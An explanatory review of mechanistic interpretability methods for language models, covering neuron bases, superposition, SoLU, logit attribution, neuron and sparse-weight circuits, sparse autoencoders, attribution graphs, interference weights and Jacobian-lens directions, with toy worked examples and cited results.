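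Gating lets a neuron have a large activation of either sign, so it can respond to two kinds of input in opposite ways. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) label each neuron they discuss with a plus or a minus. They also suggest that gating may let a layer hold more features while only a few neurons matter for any one task, though they did not test this.

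### Neurons compared with random directions

If features align with neurons, a neuron should be easier to interpret than a random direction in the same layer. Two well-known tests of this prediction on image networks reached opposite conclusions.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the held-out images that most strongly activated a single neuron with those whose layer activations had the highest dot product with a random direction. They did this for a handwritten-digit network and for AlexNet, an early network for recognizing objects in photographs. In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common with each other as those for a neuron. In the digit network, for example, one neuron favoured digits with a round lower stroke, and one random direction favoured digits with an upper straight stroke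 or a lower round one. The researchers judged the images by eye, without a score, and concluded that the neurons were no better than random directions for inspecting a layer.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a count. They assembled images in which people had marked the regions showing particular objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. The test then had four steps:

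1. For each of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations. (A unit here is a detector that the network applies at every location.)
2. Mark the regions where the unit exceeds that level.
3. Compare these regions with the regions people had marked for each concept, dividing the area of overlap by the total area that either one covers.
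4. Count the unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the result is above 0.04, and count how many different concepts the layer detects.

They then multiplied the layer's activations by a random rotation and repeated the count. The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors, and smaller rotations reduced the number by less. Later layers could undo the rotation exactly, so the rotated activations were just as useful for classifying images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the full rotation on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors fell significantly in both.

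The tests disagree largely because they measure different things. Szegedy and colleagues chose a handful of images first and then looked for anything they shared. This standard is lenient because the images that maximize almost any weighted sum of visual features tend to resemble each other. Bau and colleagues fixed the concepts in advance and checked each one against the whole image collection, so a direction that responded to several unrelated things scored poorly on all of them. Szegedy and colleagues point out that their analysis doesn't explain what the network does on other inputs.

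The second test is better evidence about alignment, but it is biased too, because a unit that detects something nobody labelled counts as uninterpretable. The threshold for calling a unit a detector is also low, at an overlap of 4%. About a fifth of the detectors remained after the rotation, so random directions aren't meaningless. Neither test involved a language model, where interpretable neurons seem to be rarer.

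### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons respond to several things that have no obvious connection. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, give the example of a neuron in an image network that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They think such a neuron is more likely to combine unrelated features than to represent a single concept that people don't recognize. They found these polysemantic neurons especially common in transformer language models.

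The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three features: French text, program code and recipes. French produces activations (n₁, n₂) of (1, 0), code produces (0, 1) and recipes produce (0.7, 0.7). The next layer can recover the features with three ReLU neurons that compute n₁ − n₂ for French, n₂ − n₁ for code and n₁ + n₂ − 1 for recipes.

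| Text | n₁ | n₂ | French | Code | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| French and code together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme works whenever a text has only one of the three features. When French and code occur together, the next layer misclassifies the combination as a recipe. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, this error occurs about once in 10,000 texts, so the extra feature may be worth it.

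Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The first is active for French and for recipes, so its activation alone doesn't tell us which is present. Rotating the axes wouldn't help, because two axes can't give each of three features its own coordinate. So a privileged basis can be hard to interpret even when no other basis is better. *Toy Models of Superposition* formally defines features as being in superposition when WᵀW has no inverse, where the columns of W are the features' directions. This must happen whenever there are more features than dimensions.

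"Toy Models of Superposition" also shows that training can produce such arrangements. Its experiments trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and recover them through a ReLU. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

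The activation function therefore makes features more likely to align with individual neurons, while the benefit of storing more features makes them more likely to spread across several. Which effect is stronger depends on how rare the features are, how much each one matters and how the layer is built, which the model's designer controls.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues tried to shift the balance with a different activation function. The standard choice at the time, GELU, multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that input alone. They used the softmax of all the inputs in the layer instead:

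SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x).

A large input to one neuron now reduces the outputs of the others, because softmax gives most of its weight to the largest inputs. A feature on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and keeps almost all of its length. A feature spread over four neurons, such as (2, 2, 2, 2), starts with the same length but becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), losing three quarters of it.

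On its own, this change made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function removed this loss in performance, and models of up to 50 billion parameters then matched ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

To compare the models, some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 text passages on which it was strongly active and had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that looked interpretable rose from about 35% with the old activation function to about 60% with the new one and an extra LayerNorm. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which chance could easily produce. A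 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the old activation function scored about halfway between the two designs, so the new function doesn't account for the whole gain.

The extra LayerNorm also lets some features survive the competition between neurons. It rescales each vector to a standard size, so it can restore a spread-out feature that SoLU has just shrunk. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models kept many features this way, as small activations across many neurons. They checked about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Unrelated text accounted for many more of its weak activations after the LayerNorm than before it. One researcher sorted the examples, without blinding.

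Performance dropped when the activation function penalized spread-out features and recovered when LayerNorm could rescale them. Elhage and colleagues consider this circumstantial evidence that models need superposition. It also complicates their main result, since someone who looks only at strong activations would miss the features in weak ones. They later warned that a neuron can respond consistently when strongly active but also respond more weakly to other things. Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of top-activating images has the same limitation.

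### Reading a neuron's write vector

Instead of asking what activates a neuron, we can ask which tokens it promotes. Multiplying its write vector v by the unembedding gives W_U v, a list with one number for every token in the vocabulary. Each number is the amount that one unit of activation adds to the token's logit, before the division by the normalization scale. The three neurons of the toy model that chose between "Mary" and "John" give these readings:

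| Neuron | Write vector | "Mary" | "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, −2) | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | (−2, 2) | −2 | −4 | 2 |

The first neuron promotes "Mary" and the second promotes "John". The third lowers both logits but lowers "John" more, so it still favours "Mary". Multiplying each neuron's logit difference by its activation and dividing by the normalisation scale gives its direct logit attribution. The logit difference is the only one of these three factors that doesn't depend on the text.

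Direct logit attribution captures the full effect of a last-layer neuron on the logits, except for its effect through the normalization scale, which is how confidence neurons work. For an earlier neuron, it leaves out everything that later layers do with the neuron's output.

A one-layer model avoids this problem because all its neurons are in the last layer. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in such a model that was active on base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. The neuron raised the logits of tokens made of random-looking upper- and lower-case letters and lowered those of common English words. The texts that activate the neuron and the tokens it promotes therefore support the same interpretation of what it does.

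Researchers have found neurons in the last layers of larger models that finish words the tokenizer has split up. One is active on the token "st" and promotes "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers". Another promotes "app" after "n", which helps it write "nappies". Neurons in early layers seemed to do the reverse, recognizing words that span several tokens. Neurons in the middle layers responded to more abstract properties, such as whether a number counts people. A list of promoted tokens is least likely to explain these middle-layer neurons.

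These are selected examples, and Elhage and colleagues present them as exploratory. Interpreting a single neuron may also reveal little about the layer's overall output, since Geva and colleagues found that a layer's top token is usually not the top token of any one neuron.

### Circuits made of neurons

Because of superposition, many researchers stopped using neurons as their basic units and trained separate networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to find other directions. Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford argue that the field gave up on neurons too early. They point out that earlier comparisons wrongly used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis, instead of the neurons' activations.

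Arora and colleagues tested both in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They used 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, scored every neuron by its influence on the logit difference between the two verb forms, and kept the highest-scoring ones as a circuit. On 40 new pairs, they measured two things:

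- Faithfulness is the share of the logit difference that remains when all neurons outside the circuit are set to their averages. The ideal value is 1.
- Completeness is the share that remains when the neurons inside the circuit are set to their averages. The ideal value is 0, despite the name.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP output coordinates. Neuron circuits were also much smaller in two Gemma 2 models. The MLP output is the neuron activations multiplied by a fixed matrix, so both vectors come from the same computation and differ mainly in their axes. Arora and colleagues attribute the gap to the privileged basis. Randomly rotating the activations, as Bau and colleagues did, would test that explanation more directly.

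At first, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than sparse autoencoder features did. A better way of scoring neurons, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the logit difference, calculated in a simplified copy of the model that keeps the attention weights, the normalization scales and part of each gate fixed at their recorded values. Unlike direct logit attribution, RelP also measures a neuron's influence through later layers.

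Multiplying each input by its gradient double-counts the product in a gated neuron. If the neuron multiplies 2 by 3, each input is credited with 6, for a total of 12, although the product is only 6. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient at every such multiplication. With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron separately at each token position.

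Neurons in a small circuit can still have more than one meaning. In the example with French, code and recipes, the first neuron would be a reliable sign of French in any set of texts without recipes. Sentences built from a few templates leave out most of what a neuron might respond to. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

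They also traced a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons. Using automatically written descriptions of what activates each neuron, they picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". These matched groups that other researchers had found in a different model with learned features. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group changed the answer to the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

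The interventions are stronger evidence than the descriptions, since the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions were meaningful. Most of the 257 neurons remain unexplained, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Training with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many coordinates.

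This constraint gives the residual stream a privileged basis too. A read vector of (1, 0) has one nonzero weight, but the rotation R turns it into (0.6, 0.8), which has two. A rotated copy of a sparse model would compute the same function but exceed the limit on nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the stream rose as they made the weights sparser, which fits this reasoning.

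Across 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, sparse models needed circuits about 16 times smaller than dense models with the same overall loss on Python code. The circuit for each task was the smallest one found that reached a given loss with everything else set to its average. These circuits include coordinates of the residual stream as well as neurons, and there is much less reason to expect those coordinates to be meaningful in a dense model. Some of the gap may therefore come from the residual stream, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how readable a dense model's neurons are.

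The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The first MLP layer writes to two coordinates of the residual stream. One is positive after any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first coordinate to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The two coordinates have clear meanings because training discouraged putting the information anywhere else.

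Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so the signal should fade as the list gets longer. Gao and colleagues predicted that the full model would omit the second bracket in long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar method. The researchers hand-picked circuits that seemed simple, and in more complex tasks concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

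The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach ever to produce a frontier model. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

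Follow-up work has studied individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have individual explanations, a far larger fraction than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. The paper's broader claim about "a large fraction of parameters" also counts the zeros, which need no explanation and make up almost all of the parameters.

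## Directions in the residual stream as units of interpretation

Training with sparse weights can make the coordinates of the residual stream interpretable, but it takes far too much compute for large models. In an ordinary model, the meaningful directions need not lie along the coordinate axes, so researchers have derived them from the output vocabulary, from dictionaries learned on the model's activations, and from the stream's effects on later computation.

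### Directions from the output vocabulary

The unembedding matrix already contains one meaningful direction for each token, the row that direct logit attribution uses. These rows rotate with the rest of the model, so each row still corresponds to the same token in every rotated copy.

At the end of the model, the prediction depends only on the residual stream's components along the unembedding rows and on the normalization scale. In earlier layers, the stream also holds information for later layers that we can't identify with these rows. For example, a previous-token head writes a vector that an induction head uses later. We can take the dot product of that vector with any token's unembedding row, but we can't learn from the result what the vector is for.

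Guda suggested in a 2026 LessWrong post that the predicted token's row is privileged in a new sense. Unlike a fixed coordinate, this direction depends on the text and changes with every prediction. Guda removed it from the stream in a range of models and ranked the remaining directions by how much the stream varies along them across prompts. The row was 84 to 87 degrees from the directions with the most variation. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 89 degrees from any given axis, so an angle this close to 90 degrees is unsurprising.

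Guda also scrambled some of these directions while the models were writing. Scrambling the ones with the most variation changed the text after about one token on average, compared with about 23 tokens for 12 random directions. However, scrambling directions with more variation also changes the stream more. And because the predicted token's row is almost perpendicular to these directions, Guda would probably have found nearly the same ones without removing that row first. There is better evidence that the predicted token organizes the rest of the stream: a measure of how tightly folded the activations are changed more steeply along Guda's ordering than along one based on variance alone. These results are preliminary and don't yet show that the token has this role.

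### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from examples of a model's activations. It is a separate small network, which researchers train to reproduce each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is the feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. Training sets the directions, the read vectors e_i, the thresholds c_i and the shared offset b to minimize the average of

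‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i.

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and λ sets the balance between them.

The second term, the penalty, picks out particular directions. Suppose French text gives the activation (3, 4) and program code gives (−4, 3). A dictionary with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) reproduces each vector exactly, using a single feature of strength 5. A dictionary with directions along the stored axes also reproduces them exactly, but it needs two features for each vector, with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. Only the penalty therefore favours the dictionary that gives French and code their own directions. If we rotate the activations, the best dictionary rotates with them and both terms stay the same. The preferred directions therefore depend on how the activations are distributed, not on the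 choice of stored axes.

This works only if the activations have such a structure. If they followed a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, every set of perpendicular axes would have the same average penalty. A dictionary can also contain more directions than the vector has coordinates, and it must if the features are in superposition. Many different sums of directions then give the same vector, and the penalty favours those with a small total strength.

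In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) turned to sparse autoencoders after trying to train models whose neurons would each have one meaning. They concluded that making neurons sparse isn't enough, and illustrated why with a small example. A model uses a single on-off neuron to help predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with a different right answer. If the neuron is active in only one situation, the model is certain there and has to guess among three answers elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is active in two situations, the model always has to guess between two answers, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The neuron with two meanings therefore gives a lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition. Training an autoencoder on squared error doesn't necessarily create this incentive.

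Bricken and colleagues used a test model that had one layer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They concluded that its features were typically interpretable and had more specific meanings than the neurons. They looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, like test loss for an ordinary model, but found nothing satisfactory.

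Later evidence shows a smaller advantage for learned features over neurons. On subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits were no larger than those made of sparse autoencoder features. That comparison covers only circuit size on one narrow task, so it doesn't show whether features have clearer meanings than neurons across all kinds of text. The residual stream has no neurons, so the only alternatives to a learned dictionary there are other ways of choosing directions.

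### Direct logit attribution for features

Once a dictionary has split an activation vector into features, we can attribute a logit to each of them. If the dictionary describes an MLP's neurons, d_i has one number per neuron, and the layer's output matrix W_out turns it into a vector in the residual stream. The feature's attribution is

f_i (u · W_out d_i) / s,

where u is an unembedding row or a difference of two rows. If the dictionary describes the layer's output instead, d_i is already a vector in the stream and we can leave out W_out.

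The three neurons in the toy model that chose between "Mary" and "John" had activations of (2, 1, 0.5). Suppose a dictionary splits this vector into 1.5 · (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) + 1 · (1, 0, 0). With the difference direction (1, 2) and the scale of 5, the attributions are as follows:

| Feature | Strength | Write vector | Output | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | (0.67, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.2 |
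| 2 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.6 |
| Sum | | | (2, 1) | 0.8 |

The neurons' attributions were 1.2, −0.6 and 0.2, which also add up to 0.8. The two splits divide the same total differently, so an attribution to a feature depends on the dictionary, even though it doesn't depend on the stored axes.

In practice the reconstruction is never exact, partly because the penalty shrinks every strength. If a feature's true strength is 1, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the second feature would have a strength of 0.9 and an attribution of 0.54. The missing 0.06 goes into an error term, which we have to include for the attributions to add up to the logit difference.

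Bricken and colleagues point out that training an autoencoder does not use a feature's effect on the model's output. Direct logit attribution is therefore an independent check on what a feature represents. If a feature is active on Chinese text and also raises the logits of Chinese characters, both facts support the same interpretation.

### Attribution graphs

A feature's direct logit attribution doesn't show what activated the feature. An attribution graph traces the computation further back for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most important logits, and each edge measures how much one node contributes to another.

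Researchers can build such graphs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so each feature has a read vector and a write vector, like a neuron. Suppose feature i in an early layer has strength f_i and write vector d_i, and feature j in a later layer has read vector e_j. At the same position, feature i directly contributes

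f_i (e_j · d_i) / s

to the input of feature j, where s is the scale of the normalization before j's layer. This is the formula for direct logit attribution with e_j in place of an unembedding row. If feature i has strength 2 and write vector (1, 1), and feature j has read vector (0.5, 1), the dot product is 1.5. At a scale of 2, feature i contributes 1.5 to the input of j. For a path through an attention head, we also multiply by the attention weight and apply the head's matrix W_O W_V.

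A graph built with transcoders keeps attention patterns and normalization scales fixed at their recorded values, as direct logit attribution does, so it can't show why a head attended where it did. It also needs separate nodes for the transcoders' errors.

### Interference between features

The dot product e_j · d_i is called a virtual weight. Virtual weights are the same for every prompt, but superposition makes it difficult to read the model's whole computation from them without the graphs. If a model stores French text along (1, 0) and recipes along (0.7, 0.7), a layer that reads the recipe direction also picks up 0.7 of any signal for French. That connection exists because the two directions have to share a small space, and it may serve no purpose.

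In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 coordinates. The model has no normalization, so its virtual weights need no correction for scale. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight worsens every prediction it affects.

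To find these weights systematically, the researchers measured two quantities. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities in either direction:

½ · average of Var_p(a),

where a lists the weight's contributions to the logits and Var_p is their variance under the model's output probabilities p. If a weight adds a to a single token's logit, the variance is p(1 − p)a². A weight that adds 5 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores about 0.00001. A weight that adds 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores about 0.1. This is how a large weight can have almost no effect.

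When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first, "E" came second and "utions" dropped far down the list. Weight size was a better guide for a feature that responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights favoured the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature for the endings of French and other European words had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens.

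Direct logit attribution would measure the push towards "utions" correctly, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had learned to write "utions" after "IN". Attribution graphs avoid part of this problem, because two features that are never active on the same prompt contribute nothing to each other. Turner and colleagues say this was the original reason for making the graphs one prompt at a time. But the push towards "utions" occurs every time the model processes "IN", so limiting the graph to a single prompt doesn't remove it.

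Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. That still leaves about 50 million weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model. In a random sample, 48% of the virtual weights were helpful on average, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of features would give a sparser description. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight takes a lot of computation even in this tiny model, so nobody knows how much interference a large model contains.

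### Directions defined by their later effects

An unembedding row describes what a vector does if it goes straight to the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define directions that include the typical effect of the later layers as well. They start from the Jacobian, a matrix of gradients that gives the change in each coordinate of the final stream for a small change in each coordinate at layer ℓ. They then average it:

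J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the researchers use the stream just before the last layer as the final stream. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) vector for a token is its unembedding row multiplied by J_ℓ. It shows which changes at layer ℓ would, on average, make the model more likely to output that token at the current position or a later one.

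Suppose J_ℓ turns (p, q) into (p + 0.5q, q) in the toy model. The unembedding row for "Mary" is (2, 1), so the J-lens vector for "Mary" is (2, 2). If the stream at that layer is (0, 1), its dot product with the unembedding row is 1, while its dot product with the J-lens vector is 2. The extra 1 comes from the 0.5q term, which represents what later layers typically do with the second coordinate. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the method would reduce to the logit lens.

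Rotating the residual stream by R turns J_ℓ into R J_ℓ Rᵀ and W_U into W_U Rᵀ, so the product W_U J_ℓ becomes W_U J_ℓ Rᵀ, and every J-lens vector rotates with the stream. Like the unembedding rows, these directions depend on the function the model computes and not on the axes in which its weights are stored.

There are more J-lens vectors than coordinates in the stream, so together they can usually produce any vector in it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the set of positively weighted sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. A vector's J-space component is the sum closest to it. In Sonnet 4.5, these components never account for more than 10% of the activation variance beyond what random directions explain.

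### Testing the J-space

The main test replaces one concept with another. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The test expresses the relevant part of the stream as a combination of the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", then swaps their coefficients and leaves the rest unchanged. This changes the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

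This could also happen if the vector for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8". An experiment tested this by swapping either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the stream. They computed a vector for each concept without the J-lens, averaging activations from prompts about the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split this vector into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. In one task, the model had to name something it had been told to think of, such as a sport, and a swap counted as successful if the new item reached the top five predictions. In two-step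 questions like the one about the spider, the new answer had to be the top prediction.

| Part swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

The J-space component held only about 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance in the naming task and 10% to 15% in the two-step questions. When the researchers also held the relevant J-space contents at their original values, the success rate for the rest of the vector fell to zero in the naming task and 6% in the two-step questions. Most of that part's effect had therefore come from later layers rebuilding the concept in the J-space.

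The naming result follows partly from how the method works, because J-lens vectors are defined as directions that make the model output particular words. The two-step questions are better evidence, since the model never outputs the intermediate word. The method also works unevenly across kinds of question. In a broader test of 16 kinds, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Swaps of countries worked 42 times out of 48, while swaps of number words never worked unless the researchers doubled the strength of the change.

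Some computations don't use the J-space even when the relevant concept is there. Given a passage in Spanish, the model named a Spanish-language author when asked for one, and swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the answer to Victor Hugo. The same swap had no effect when the model continued the passage; it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally prominent in the J-lens in both cases. A readable direction can thus hold correct information that the model isn't using for its current task.

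The model's weights also act differently on J-lens vectors than on other directions. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions, but it responded no more strongly to the write vectors of single neurons than to random directions. Certain attention heads also copied J-lens vectors between positions. As a control, the researchers rotated all the J-lens vectors together, which preserved the angles between them, and left the weights unchanged. The best heads for copying the rotated vectors did much worse than the best heads for copying the originals. Rotating the weights along with the vectors would have changed nothing, so the result depends on how the vectors are aligned with the weights.

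Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, a small store of information that many parts of the brain share, but they take no position on subjective experience. Their evidence about directions doesn't depend on the comparison, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic's own models. The code is public, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model, not the main experiments.

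### J-lens vectors and learned features compared

J-lens vectors take less compute to obtain than a learned dictionary, but they can represent only concepts that fit in a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". In roughly the first third of the layers, the results are mostly unreadable, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model or the method is responsible. Learned features aren't tied to the vocabulary, but someone has to work out what each one means.

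The researchers used the J-lens to measure how strongly the directions of sparse autoencoder features, including those in a dictionary of about a million, favoured a small number of tokens. After they excluded features that mainly predict the next token, at most about 15% of the features in a layer passed their threshold. One that passed was active on text about numerical limits and pointed towards "limit" in several languages. Low-scoring features often tracked structure, such as the loop variable in code or the first digit of a page range in a citation. Their top tokens were unrelated to what activated them. This supports the view that much of the stream holds information that later layers use and that no vocabulary direction describes well.

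In some middle layers, the features that scored highest on this measure affected the next MLP layer even more strongly than the J-lens vectors did. The researchers suggest that these features may lie closer to the directions the model uses, because they don't have to correspond to single tokens.

Claude Opus 4.6 also served as an automated auditor, checking 18 claims about what the same model had been representing during recorded conversations. It scored modestly higher with the J-lens than with sparse autoencoder features on four claims and lower on one. The benchmark covered only six conversations, and the answers treated as correct came from a third interpretability method, so the results are weak evidence about which kind of direction is better in general.

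### Objections to features as directions

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries, because training starts from random weights and is not guaranteed to reach a single best solution, and because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size. In a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a model is really composed of features or features are just a convenient description. They found similar features in different models, which suggests that at least some features are not just accidents of one training run. J-lens vectors largely avoid this variation, because the model and the set of texts fully determine the average Jacobian.

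The sparsity penalty may also create features that the model doesn't use as units. Suppose a model represents two properties along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both often occur together with strength 1. Describing (1, 1) with two features adds 2 to the penalty, while using a single feature along (0.71, 0.71) adds only 1.41. A large enough dictionary tends to add a feature for the combination, even if every later layer handles the two properties separately. Looking at the texts that activate this feature wouldn't expose the problem, because it would respond consistently to the combination. A better test is to change one property at a time and see whether later layers respond to each on its own.

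Some representations may not be single directions. A model could place the days of the week around a circle, so that each day is represented by its angle in a plane spanned by two directions. A dictionary could still have one feature for each day, but the list of features wouldn't show that Sunday is next to Monday. Apparent exceptions can also turn out to be directions. Bricken and colleagues mention a case in which researchers found features that didn't seem to be directions, until Neel Nanda found another interpretation under which they were.

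A list of active directions can also leave out how concepts relate to one another. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" in the stream doesn't show how the model connects them. A sentence about a black cat and a white dog would activate the same four concepts as one about a white cat and a black dog. A model that answers questions about both animals correctly has to track which colour belongs to which animal, and it may do this partly by attending to the separate words, without any direction for the pair.
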